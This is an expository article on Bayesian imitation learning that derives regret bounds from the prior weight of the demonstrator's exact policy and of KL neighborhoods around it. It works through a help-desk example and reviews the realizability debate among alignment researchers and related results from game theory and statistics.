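# Prior mass near the demonstrator: Bayesian imitation bounds when the exact policy has almost no prior weight

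## What does a Bayesian imitator do, and why does prior weight matter?

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a system is given a record of what an expert did in each situation and learns to predict what the expert would do next. The system gets no score or reward. Engineers use imitation learning for self-driving cars and robot control, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also counts text generation by language models as an application.

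A Bayesian imitator makes these predictions from a list of candidate rules, any of which might be the expert's. Each candidate starts with a weight, its prior probability, and the weights shift toward the candidates that predict the expert's actions well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. Its total prediction error is guaranteed to stay below a bound that holds in any environment and over any length of time. The bound depends only on the prior weight of the expert's exact rule.

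### Policies, histories and a small example

At each step the demonstrator, also called the expert, takes an action and the environment responds with an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each history. The demonstrator, usually a human, follows one such policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) allows policies and environments to depend on the entire history, and the environment never restarts.

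Suppose the demonstrator works at a help desk, where requests are either routine or unusual, and either answers each request or escalates it to a specialist. The imitator has three candidate policies, each with prior weight 1/3. The selective policy escalates 10% of routine requests and 80% of unusual ones, the brisk policy escalates 10% of all requests, and the coin-flip policy escalates half of them. The demonstrator follows the selective policy, so the problem is realizable, meaning that the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates. The candidate class would be misspecified if it did not include the selective policy.

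The first request is unusual. The imitator's probability of escalating it is the average of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, or about 0.47. The demonstrator escalates. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to this action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The table continues with a routine request, which the demonstrator answers, and a second unusual one, which the demonstrator escalates.

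| Candidate | Prior weight | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.333 | 0.571 | 0.679 | 0.811 |
| Brisk | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Coin-flip | 0.333 | 0.357 | 0.236 | 0.176 |

When the third request arrives, the imitator's probability of escalation is 0.67, up from 0.47 for the same kind of request at the start.

In symbols, let w(π) be the prior weight of policy π and w(π | hₜ) its posterior weight after history hₜ. The imitator's prediction rule m is the Bayesian mixture

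m(a | hₜ) = Σ w(π | hₜ) · π(a | hₜ),

where the sum runs over the candidates. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a mixture over policies in just this way. The mixture is a policy too, since it gives a probability for each action after each history.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) show in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that predicting step by step with posterior weights is the same as averaging the candidates' probabilities for the whole sequence with the original prior weights. Most of the later argument relies on this property. For the first two actions, the imitator's probabilities were 0.467 and 0.757, and their product is 0.353. The three candidates gave the same pair of actions probabilities of 0.72, 0.09 and 0.25, and the plain average of those is also 0.353. The two figures match because each step's rescaling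 of the weights cancels against the prediction of the step before.

### Log loss, KL divergence and regret

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The loss is near zero for a confident, correct prediction and infinite if the prediction gave probability zero to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Some papers use bits instead, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) does for divergence.

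On the first two requests, the imitator's losses are 0.76 and 0.28 nats. The demonstrator's policy also has some loss because it is random. It gave the two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so its losses are 0.22 and 0.11 nats. The imitator's excess loss over the two requests is therefore 0.71 nats.

For a single prediction, the expected excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q the predicted one,

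KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under P. On an unusual request, the divergence of the selective policy is 0.19 nats from the coin-flip policy and 1.36 nats from the brisk policy. The second figure is larger because the brisk policy gives probability 0.1 to an action the demonstrator takes with probability 0.8.

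Regret is the imitator's expected total log loss minus the demonstrator's, over a horizon of T steps. Haussler and Opper (1996) point out in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* that the same quantity appears in several other fields. In data compression, it is the expected extra length of a code designed without knowing the true distribution. In gambling theory, it is the expected reduction in the logarithm of compounded wealth from not knowing that distribution.

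### Why the environment cancels

Histories contain observations as well as actions, and the imitator in the example has no model of which requests customers will send. It does not need one. Let μ be the environment, a rule that gives a probability for each observation after each history and action. Taking the first request as fixed, the probability of a whole interaction under policy π splits into two products:

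P_π(interaction) = [ Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) ] × [ Πₜ μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) ].

The second bracket does not depend on the policy. For the demonstrator d and the mixture m in the same environment, it is the same number, so it drops out of the ratio:

ln( P_d / P_m ) = Σₜ ln( d(aₜ | hₜ) / m(aₜ | hₜ) ).

Now take the expectation of both sides over interactions in which the demonstrator acts. The left side becomes the KL divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories. Each term on the right becomes the expected divergence of a single step:

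KL(P_d || P_m) = Σₜ E_d[ KL( d(· | hₜ) || m(· | hₜ) ) ].

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and both sides equal the regret. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) carries out the cancellation for Gaussian trajectories, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses the identity for any two policies in a finite decision process. The argument holds without either restriction, provided the environment reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness.

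The expectation on the right-hand side is over histories that the demonstrator produces, so the imitator's accuracy on other histories does not count. Divergence also adds up across steps, so even a small divergence of 0.01 nats per step comes to 100 nats over 10,000 steps.

### The exact-weight bound

The mixture's probability for any interaction x is a weighted sum of the candidates' probabilities, with only nonnegative terms. Dropping every term except the demonstrator's gives the first line below, and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the second.

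P_m(x) = Σ w(π) · P_π(x) ≥ w(d) · P_d(x)

−ln P_m(x) ≤ −ln P_d(x) − ln w(d)

The imitator's total loss therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most −ln w(d), where w(d) is the exact weight, the prior probability of the demonstrator's policy. (The environment terms appear on both sides of the second line and cancel as before.) Since the inequality holds for every interaction, it also holds on average, so the regret is at most −ln w(d), regardless of the horizon T. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, stresses that the mixture's loss exceeds that of any candidate with weight w by at most −ln w, whatever process generates the data. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, uses the same inequality as the basis for a theory of agents that learn by imitation.

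The bound also follows from Bayes' rule. On any given interaction, the imitator's excess loss equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. After two requests in the example, that ratio is 0.679 / 0.333, and its logarithm is the 0.71 nats found above. A posterior weight cannot exceed 1, so with a prior weight of 1/3 the excess loss cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

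If the prior gives the demonstrator's exact policy a weight of 1/1000, the imitator's total divergence from the demonstrator is at most 6.9 nats, however many steps there are. By the chain rule, this total is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so at most 69 steps can have an expected divergence of 0.1 nats or more. The bound grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks, so a weight of one in a million raises it to just 13.8 nats. With equal weights on N candidates, the bound is ln N. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) describes this result as well known.

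A toy problem from Cohen and colleagues gives a sense of scale. An employee at a travel agency picks restaurant features for three clients. Twelve numbers describe each candidate policy, and each number takes one of three values, which makes 531,441 candidates. A plain Bayesian mixture with equal weights on all of them would have a regret of at most 13.2 nats. Spread over the 32,768 steps of their simulation, that is 0.0004 nats per step. (The imitator they actually study is more cautious than a plain mixture.)

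The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many candidates of similar weight nearly match the demonstrator, but one departs from it at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. Each step rules out only one candidate, so the weight on the demonstrator's policy rises slowly. A long run of good predictions therefore doesn't prove that the imitator has found that policy, because candidates that haven't yet disagreed with the demonstrator keep their share of the weight.

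### Prediction, action and zero weight

So far, the imitator has only predicted the demonstrator's actions on the demonstrator's own histories. Once the imitator chooses the actions, a small early error can lead to situations that the demonstrator would rarely or never have reached, where the expectation in the chain rule offers little protection. Foster and colleagues describe this problem, which is usually called distribution shift. The imitator's own actions also carry no information about the demonstrator, so, as Ortega argues, an agent should not treat its own actions as evidence when updating its weights.

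Even for pure prediction, the bound requires positive prior weight on the demonstrator's exact policy. If w(d) = 0, then −ln w(d) is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the regret, which may be large or small.

If the selective policy is removed from the help-desk imitator's list and half of all requests are unusual, the coin-flip policy is the better predictor of the two that remain, but it still loses 0.28 nats per request on average. The imitator settles on it, and the regret grows at about that rate as long as requests continue. Choosing a better prior does not always help. Ryabko constructs an uncountable class of predictors for which every Bayesian mixture, whatever its prior, has regret against the class that grows linearly with the horizon on some data. A predictor from outside the class avoids this linear growth.

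We can add a third candidate to the two that remain, one that matches the selective policy on routine requests but escalates 79% of unusual ones instead of 80%. The demonstrator's exact weight is still zero, so the exact-weight bound is still infinite. But the new candidate loses only 0.0003 nats per unusual request, so it would take more than 3,000 such requests to lose one nat.

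## Why does the exact human policy get almost no prior weight?

The exact-weight bound depends on the prior weight of the demonstrator's own policy. For a human demonstrator, that weight is zero or negligible, for reasons that depend on the kind of prior. A continuous prior over parameters typically gives any single policy probability zero. A prior over computer programs can give the human's policy a positive weight, but that weight halves with each extra bit in the program's description. A policy class small enough to run on a real computer probably doesn't contain the human's policy.

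### Continuous priors over parameters

Suppose the help-desk imitator's prior fixes the demonstrator's escalation rate for routine requests at its true value, but is uniform between 0 and 1 over her rate for unusual requests. Her true rate for unusual requests is 0.8. The prior probability that this rate is between 0.79 and 0.81 is 0.02, and the probability that it is between 0.799 and 0.801 is 0.002. The probability that it is exactly 0.8 is zero, so the exact weight is also zero.

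The exact human policy also gets almost no prior weight when a designer draws a neural network's parameters from a continuous distribution. Exceptions arise because different parameters can produce the same policy. If a network always takes its top-scoring action, for example, a small change to the parameters often leaves every choice the same, so a region of parameter space can share one deterministic policy. This usually doesn't happen when a network outputs probabilities, because a tiny change to one parameter in the last layer is enough to change them.

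The prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly 0.8 even on a computer, where storing each parameter with a limited number of bits makes the prior discrete. The number 0.8 has no finite binary expansion, so a rate stored in binary can only approximate it.

### Priors over programs

Cohen and colleagues avoid a prior weight of zero by allowing only a finite or countable set of candidates and giving each a positive weight. Their example is the set of all programs that compute a policy, where a program of length ℓ bits gets a prior weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit of length then adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the exact-weight bound.

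A program for a particular person would be very long. The imitator's history begins when the imitation begins, so the program must already contain everything the person brings to the task, including language, skills and decades of memories. It must also give the exact probability of every action in every situation. The travel agent in Cohen and colleagues' toy problem works by intuition and couldn't write her probabilities down, but a program that matched her exactly would have to state or compute them. (If one of the probabilities were an uncomputable number, no program would match her.)

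Michael Cohen presented the work in a February 2021 AI Alignment Forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the first comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the prior probability of the correct demonstrator is below 2^(−10^14). At that weight, the exact-weight bound is about 7 × 10^13 nats. A person who acted once a second for 80 years would take about 2.5 billion actions, so the bound would allow an average excess loss of some 27,000 nats per action. An imitator that guessed evenly among a million possible actions would lose only 13.8 nats per action.

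Christiano's figure is a guess, and any such figure depends on the programming language, because a policy with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing a language. This uncertainty affects their own imitator, whose caution setting should be a few orders of magnitude below the demonstrator's prior weight. Whoever chooses the setting therefore has to estimate that weight, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on how.

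### Classes that a computer can run

Nobody can run a mixture over all programs. Cohen and colleagues mention keeping only the programs that run in linear time, which makes their imitator computable but, they say, only marginally more practical. An engineer would have to use a far smaller class, which probably wouldn't contain the human's policy.

Their theorems rule this out through Assumption 1, "Realizability", which places the demonstrator's policy in the candidate class. They list the assumption among the main weaknesses of their results and call it infeasible in many contexts, arguing that a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ from the true one. They mention approximate realizability, in which some candidate is close to the demonstrator "in some sense", but leave it outside the paper's scope. They conjecture that if the best approximation in the class rarely produces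 a certain bad event, then plausibly the imitator will rarely produce it either.

A small change to the toy problem breaks the assumption. The candidate class allows the travel agent only rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for each restaurant feature. If her rate for one feature were 0.7, every candidate would be wrong, though the nearest would lose only 0.0025 nats each time she made a decision about that feature.

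### The dispute over realizability

Cohen argued in a forum post that imitation avoids a well-known obstacle to realizability. An agent that models the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, so its model would have to contain itself. An imitator only has to model the demonstrator and, as Cohen put it, "can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling".

Three months later, Demski disagreed in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Demski was criticizing the "consensus algorithm", a general scheme in which a system acts only when its leading hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a human for feedback. The scheme is safe only if a correct and harmless hypothesis always stays among the leaders, say in the top 100. Demski thought this unrealistic even for imitation, because competing hypotheses can predict well by luck. It would also be very hard to include an exact copy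 of Demski's brain among the hypotheses. Even if the brain had just 100 neurons, with ten meaningfully different configurations each, there would be 10^100 possibilities, and the algorithm would need that many times the processing power of a human brain.

This objection is about computing power, which is separate from prior weight. A plain Bayesian mixture with equal weights on 10^100 candidates would have a regret of at most 230 nats, which is modest over a long horizon, but nobody could run it. (The guarantees for Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator worsen much faster as the weight shrinks.) At Christiano's estimate, by contrast, the bound would be useless even with unlimited computing power.

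In the comments on Demski's post, Cohen called realizability for imitation "Realistic in theory!", because the model doesn't need to include the computer. But Cohen did not think anyone could, in practice, compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. Demski contested the theoretical claim as well, asking whether the computer really has no causal influence on the person it imitates. Cohen answered that the theory assumes a demonstrator whose behavior doesn't depend on the computer's operation, and that in practice the computer is not among the most important causes of what a person does. Cohen also said the work was done in a setting where the realizability problem doesn't arise, and did not claim to have solved it.

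They also disagreed about what happens when no candidate is exactly right. Cohen suggested analyzing the best realistic candidate instead. Demski doubted there would be a single best one. He gave the example of imitating Sally, who has unpredictable opinions about flowers, butter and salt. Each leading hypothesis models her well in general and has made a lucky guess about one of these subjects. If butter unexpectedly dominates Sally's life for a while, a hypothesis that guessed right about flowers loses most of its weight, even though it would have done well if flowers had come up instead. Demski argued that without realizability, the leading hypothesis can keep changing forever. Cohen accepted that this could happen over an infinite run, but he had in mind a finite one, in which some hypothesis is best at the end. An intelligent system could also combine the hypothesis about butter with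 the one about flowers.

Demski's example is a serious problem for an imitator that relies on one particular hypothesis staying among the most probable. It is less of a problem for a plain mixture used for prediction, because the mixture's loss guarantee covers every candidate at once and doesn't require identifying the best one.

The issue also came up in the comments on Cohen's post, where the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger debated Kosoy's proposal to train a predictor on synthetic environments. Kosoy said realizability should be questioned, and explained that in a Bayesian setting it means the guarantees scale with the prior probability of the truth. Hubinger agreed that realizability, defined this way, was the difficulty, and doubted that the assumption would apply in practice.

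In a comment, Christiano asked for a future theorem with a tighter bound than one based on the probability of the truth alone, because he expected that probability to be quite low even after the imitator has learned some relevant facts about the demonstrator. He also expected that getting a tighter bound would mean giving up realizability.

Cohen's answer was that the weight on the truth should rise quickly at first, since at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight would fail to predict even one paragraph of text. The paper similarly suggests letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. But if the weight started at 2^(−10^14) and doubled with every action, it would need about 10^14 actions to become substantial, which is three million years at one action per second. A long passage of text could rule out far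 more than half of the hypotheses at once, but the weight on the exact policy stops rising quickly once the remaining candidates behave almost exactly like the demonstrator.

### The grain of truth in game theory

Game theorists ran into a similar problem in the 1990s. In an infinitely repeated game, each player can hold a belief about how the others will play, update it by Bayes' rule and choose the best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) asked when such players end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Their main condition was absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive true probability also has positive probability under the player's belief. It is sufficient, but not necessary, for the belief to contain a "grain of truth", meaning positive weight on the exact strategies the others are using. This is the counterpart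 of a positive exact weight.

Kalai and Lehrer relied on a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962, as Miller and Sanchirico recount in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*. The theorem, as stated in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, is that if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the belief, then the belief's forecast of the entire future converges to the true forecast with probability one.

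An imitator doesn't need absolute continuity to predict well. The help-desk imitator with an evenly spread prior doesn't satisfy it. With true probability one, the demonstrator escalates exactly 80% of unusual requests in the long run, but the imitator gives that event probability zero however much it has seen. Its next prediction can still be accurate. After k escalations in n unusual requests, it gives another escalation probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), so if the demonstrator has escalated 800 of the first 1,000, it predicts 0.7994.

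Kalai and Lehrer (1994) introduced a condition that fits this case, weak merging, which requires only that forecasts of the next period become accurate. Noguchi (2015) notes that weak merging is enough for players to learn a Nash equilibrium, and that most later work has concentrated on it. Noguchi also showed that a single prior can learn a set of random processes in this sense exactly when a countable family of "conditioning rules", which describe the regularities in a process, can eventually generate the set. A learnable set may be uncountable, like the set of all possible escalation rates, in which case no prior can give every member positive weight.

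The closest parallel to neighborhood mass is in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996). It studies a still weaker property, almost weak merging, in which predictions of the near future become accurate at almost all times. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this property and shows that many beliefs meet it without absolute continuity. For example, it is enough for the belief to be "diffused around" the truth. *Relative Entropy in Sequential Decision Problems* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) shows that a decision-maker's behavior becomes optimal in the long run when relative entropy is low, though that name is more commonly used for KL divergence.

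However, a belief doesn't automatically get close to the truth. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico consider two observers who draw their priors at random and then watch the same sequence of zeros and ones. Under a broad definition of a random draw, the probability that the two priors weakly merge is zero. Almost surely, each observer is certain that the sequence belongs to a set that the other considers impossible. Miller and Sanchirico meant the result as a criticism of the rational-learning literature, whose regularity conditions can look milder than they are. The designer of an imitator therefore can't assume that its prior puts mass near the human's policy.

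These results concern infinite sequences, and none bounds the errors a learner makes before its predictions become accurate. Over a finite horizon, a belief that gives positive probability to every possible sequence has a finite divergence from the truth, and the size of that divergence is what matters.

### Policies that behave almost alike

Much of the detail that makes the exact human policy improbable has little or no effect on what the person does over a finite horizon. Suppose a program for the help-desk worker includes 1,000 bits of childhood memories that never influence how she handles a request. A program that leaves them out predicts the same actions, and if it is 1,000 bits shorter, its prior weight is 2^1,000 times as large.

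Action probabilities work in a similar way. Suppose the worker handles 1,000 types of request and has her own escalation rate for each, written as a 32-bit binary fraction. A prior that treats all such policies as equally likely gives hers a weight of 2^(−32,000), so the exact-weight bound is about 22,000 nats. But 2^25,000 policies share the first seven bits of each of her rates, and none differs from her by more than 0.008 in any rate. They all predict her almost as well as her own policy does. For a rate near 0.8, a difference of that size adds at most about 0.0002 nats of expected log loss per request, so it would take roughly 5,000 requests of that type to add one nat. Together, these policies have a prior weight of 2^(−7,000), which is 2^25,000 times that of her exact policy. The negative logarithm of their combined weight is about 4,900 nats, which is still large but much smaller than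 22,000.

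## How does prior mass near the demonstrator bound the imitator's loss?

An imitator can predict a demonstrator well without giving any weight to the demonstrator's exact policy if its prior gives enough weight to policies that behave almost the same way. The bound on its regret has two terms. The first is the negative logarithm of the combined prior weight of these nearby policies, which is added only once. The second grows by a small amount at every step because the nearby policies are slightly wrong.

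The simplest case has a single nearby policy, like the one that escalates 79% of unusual help-desk requests instead of the demonstrator's 80%. If the imitator gives equal prior weight to this policy, the brisk policy and the coin-flip policy, its loss exceeds that of the 79% policy by at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The difference between 79% and 80% adds 0.15 nats over 1,000 requests, half of them unusual. The regret is therefore at most 1.25 nats, even though the exact-weight bound is infinite.

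Under a continuous prior, each nearby policy also has weight zero, so the argument has to use the weight of a set of nearby policies.

### Two definitions of a KL neighborhood

A KL neighborhood of radius ε is the set of policies whose divergence from the demonstrator is at most ε per step. Since policies can depend on the history, there are two ways to make "per step" precise. The every-history neighborhood contains each policy π that satisfies

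KL( d(· | h) || π(· | h) ) ≤ ε for every history h.

The average neighborhood depends on the number of steps n in the horizon. It contains each policy whose divergence averages at most ε over those n steps, on the histories that the demonstrator produces:

(1/n) Σₜ E_d[ KL( d(· | hₜ) || π(· | hₜ) ) ] ≤ ε.

By the chain rule, this condition is the same as KL(P_d || P_π) ≤ nε, where P_d and P_π are the distributions over whole interactions of n steps. In *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, Sancetta (2012) works directly with this total divergence and notes that most of the literature divides it by the number of steps.

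Suppose one request in 10,000 is a report of fraud, and the demonstrator always escalates these reports. A candidate escalates only 10% of them but otherwise matches her. The candidate's divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on a fraud report and 0.00023 nats averaged over all requests. With a radius of 0.0005, the candidate is in the average neighborhood but far outside the every-history neighborhood. If fraud reports became ten times as common, the candidate would be outside the average neighborhood too.

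At any given radius, the average neighborhood contains the every-history neighborhood, so it has at least as much prior mass and gives a bound at least as strong. But the mass of the every-history neighborhood doesn't depend on the environment or the horizon, so a designer who knows neither can still try to estimate it. The proof below works for both neighborhoods. From here on, "KL neighborhood" means the average version unless stated otherwise.

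### Why the demonstrator comes first

Regret is an average over what the demonstrator does, so the demonstrator's distribution comes first in the divergence. The order matters most when a candidate gives probability zero to something the demonstrator does. Suppose she escalates 1% of password requests and a candidate never escalates them. The divergence is infinite with the demonstrator first but only 0.01 nats with the candidate first. The infinite value is relevant because the first time she escalates a password request, the candidate's log loss becomes infinite and Bayes' rule cuts its weight to zero.

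The opposite mistake, giving a small probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, adds little divergence. If the demonstrator never escalates password requests, a candidate that escalates 1% of them is 0.01 nats away from her.

Haussler and Opper study a family of distributions in which this asymmetry sharply divides the candidates. In a help-desk version, the demonstrator takes two minutes to reply plus a random extra time, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. (For continuous quantities like time, the divergence uses probability densities instead of probabilities.) A candidate with the same rule but a minimum of 1.9 minutes is 0.1 nats away. A candidate with a minimum of 2.1 minutes is infinitely far away, because it gives zero density to some of the demonstrator's replies. The KL neighborhood lies entirely on one side of the true minimum, but a prior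 with positive density on that side still gives it positive mass.

A designer can remove infinite divergences by mixing a little uniform noise into every candidate. With K possible actions and a noise level λ, the noisy version of π is

π′(a | h) = (1 − λ) · π(a | h) + λ/K.

Every action now has a probability of at least λ/K, so no candidate's divergence at any step exceeds ln(K/λ). A candidate that was already close to the demonstrator stays close, because the noise adds at most −ln(1 − λ) nats per step, or about λ. With λ = 0.01, the candidate that never escalated password requests now escalates 0.5% of them, and its divergence from the demonstrator on such a request falls from infinity to 0.0019 nats.

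The noise has to enter every candidate at every step. Adding one purely random policy to the list also keeps the imitator's loss finite, but it doesn't prevent the other candidates from being eliminated. If the list holds only the random policy and a candidate that never escalates password requests, that candidate is eliminated the first time the demonstrator escalates one, and the imitator guesses at random from then on.

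Haussler and Opper use noise only in their proofs, so their upper bound holds for a mixture of the original candidates even when the divergences in the formula refer to noisy substitutes. The bound holds on average over demonstrators drawn from the prior, because the original mixture has the lowest average regret of any predictor, including the mixture of noisy candidates. For individual demonstrators, the same bound holds with an extra γ nats, except on a set with prior probability at most e^(−γ), or about 0.7% when γ = 5. A particular human could be in that set, so an engineer who wants a guarantee for that human would do better to put the noise into the candidates themselves.

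### The proof

Let B be the KL neighborhood of radius ε, let Prior(B) be its total prior probability, and let x be an interaction of n steps. The mixture's probability for x is an average over all candidates, which is a sum for a countable class and an integral for a continuous one. The proof starts by dropping every candidate outside B:

P_m(x) = ∫ P_π(x) w(dπ) ≥ ∫_B P_π(x) w(dπ) = Prior(B) · M_B(x).

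Here M_B is the mixture over B alone, with the prior weights in B scaled up to sum to 1. The inequality holds because the omitted terms can't be negative, as in the exact-weight bound.

Taking negative logarithms, subtracting the demonstrator's own loss and averaging over the demonstrator's interactions gives

regret ≤ −ln Prior(B) + KL(P_d || M_B).

The remaining task is to bound the last term, which is the regret of an imitator that starts out knowing that the right policy is somewhere near the demonstrator's. This takes Jensen's inequality: because the negative logarithm is a convex function, the negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms. If two policies give an interaction probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, their equal mixture gives it 0.3 and has a loss of 1.20 nats, while the two policies' own losses average 1.50 nats. Applied to M_B,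 the inequality becomes

KL(P_d || M_B) ≤ average over π in B of KL(P_d || P_π) ≤ nε.

The last step uses the definition of the neighborhood, since every policy in B has a total divergence of at most nε. Combining the two results gives the neighborhood bound:

regret ≤ −ln Prior(B) + nε.

The environment's probabilities cancel as they did in the exact-weight bound, so the imitator still needs no model of the environment. The steps don't have to be independent, and the demonstrator's policy doesn't have to be one of the candidates. The proof works for every radius ε, so the smallest value of the bound over all ε is also a valid bound.

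If the demonstrator's policy has positive weight, B can be that policy alone and ε can be zero, which gives the exact-weight bound. The neighborhood bound is weaker because it holds only on average over the demonstrator's interactions, while the exact-weight bound holds for every interaction. The average is needed because even a policy very close to the demonstrator's can do badly on an unlucky run of actions.

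For the help-desk worker with 1,000 types of request, the neighborhood bound is less than a quarter of the exact-weight bound if all her rates are near 0.8. The policies that share the first seven bits of each of her rates give a bound of roughly 5,040 nats over a million requests, or 0.005 nats per request. Their prior weight contributes about 4,850 nats and their errors about 190.

A designer who is unsure which class of policies to use can average over several. Sancetta shows that the bound then grows only by the negative logarithm of the prior weight on the class that contains the good neighborhood. Splitting the prior equally between two classes adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the horizon.

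Sancetta also states that if every KL neighborhood has positive prior mass, the regret per step goes to zero as the horizon n grows. The reasoning is simplest for every-history neighborhoods, whose mass doesn't change with n. For any fixed radius ε, the one-time term in the bound goes to zero when divided by n, leaving at most ε per step in the limit. This holds for every ε, however small, so the regret per step must go to zero.

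### A sharper form

The neighborhood bound ignores every policy outside B, and it treats the policies inside as though they were all at the edge. A sharper bound gives each policy credit according to its own divergence. Let Dₙ(π) = KL(P_d || P_π) be a policy's total divergence from the demonstrator over n steps. Then

regret ≤ −ln ∫ exp( −Dₙ(π) ) w(dπ).

To prove the bound, let L_π(x) be policy π's excess loss on interaction x, meaning its loss minus the demonstrator's. The imitator's excess loss on x is −ln ∫ exp(−L_π(x)) w(dπ). This expression is concave in the policies' excess losses, so by Jensen's inequality its average over interactions is at most its value with each L_π(x) replaced by its average, Dₙ(π), which gives the bound.

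The neighborhood bound follows from restricting the integral to the policies in B, which can only make it smaller. Every policy in B has Dₙ(π) ≤ nε, so exp(−Dₙ(π)) is at least exp(−nε), and the integral is at least Prior(B) · exp(−nε). The integral's negative logarithm is therefore at most −ln Prior(B) + nε.

Suppose 1% of the prior is on policies with a total divergence of 1 nat, another 10% is on policies with a total divergence of 3 nats, and the rest is on policies whose divergence is too large to affect the bound. A neighborhood that contains only the closest policies gives a bound of 4.6 + 1 = 5.6 nats. A larger neighborhood that contains both groups gives 2.2 + 3 = 5.2 nats. The sharper form gives 4.7 nats, because it counts both groups but uses the smaller divergence for the closer policies.

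The sharper form also has an equivalent version as a minimum over all distributions q on the candidates:

−ln ∫ exp( −Dₙ(π) ) w(dπ) = min over q of { average of Dₙ(π) under q + KL(q || w) }.

Any choice of q therefore gives a valid bound. Its two terms are the average divergence Dₙ(π) under q and KL(q || w), the divergence of q from the prior w. The neighborhood bound takes q to be the prior restricted to B, for which KL(q || w) is exactly −ln Prior(B). The best q weights each policy in proportion to its prior weight times exp(−Dₙ(π)), so weight shifts toward policies near the demonstrator without a sharp cutoff.

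### Origins of the bound

The requirement of positive prior mass in every KL neighborhood is older than the bound. As *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) recounts, Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1964 that under this condition the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the truth, in a weak sense of "close". Stronger kinds of concentration usually need further conditions, such as the limit on prior mass near very rough densities in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999).

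The neighborhood bound comes from Andrew Barron's 1987 chapter, *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?* The chapter studies an estimator of an unknown probability density that averages the candidate densities by their posterior weight. This average is the Bayesian mixture's prediction of the next observation. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, trace the bound to that chapter, which gives it for arbitrary priors.

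Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, build on Barron's calculation to show that if a neighborhood of radius ε has prior mass of at least about e^(−nε), then the average divergence of the predictions over n steps is of order ε. They point out that this bound requires only a local property of the prior. Theorems about how fast a posterior converges also need global conditions on the complexity of the candidate class or on how the prior spreads over it, which often make the guaranteed rate slower.

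Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, introduced a related quantity called the index of resolvability. Suppose someone describes n observations by first naming one candidate distribution q, which takes a description of length L(q), and then encoding the observations with a code designed for q. The index is the smallest possible expected excess length per observation:

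min over q of { L(q)/n + KL(p || q) },

where p is the true distribution. (The journal misprinted this formula in the introduction, and Barron and Cover (1991) fixed it in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*.) They proved that the index bounds the excess length of the whole description, as well as the rate at which an estimator that selects a single candidate converges to the truth. If L(q) is the negative logarithm of a candidate's prior weight, then n times the index is the best bound that any single nearby candidate can give, like the 1.25 nats from the 79% policy.

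For estimators that select one candidate, Brinda and Klusowski (2017), in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties*, note that this bound holds for finite samples and that the truth need not be among the candidates, as long as some candidate has a finite divergence from it. They also note that the bound applies to discrete sets of candidates and is too large by a factor of about ln n in smooth families with a fixed number of parameters. A Bayesian imitator with a continuous prior needs the neighborhood version instead.

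Haussler and Opper proved the sharper form for independent observations, using an inequality from statistical physics. They credit Barron with a similar upper bound. Their main addition was a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller Rényi divergence in place of KL divergence. The lower bound holds, up to a slack of γ nats, for all demonstrators outside a set of prior probability at most e^(−γ). For a smooth parametric family and a long horizon, the upper and lower bounds differ by about 0.69 nats per parameter, apart from the slack. So for most demonstrators drawn from a prior over such a family, the sharper form can't be far above the true regret.

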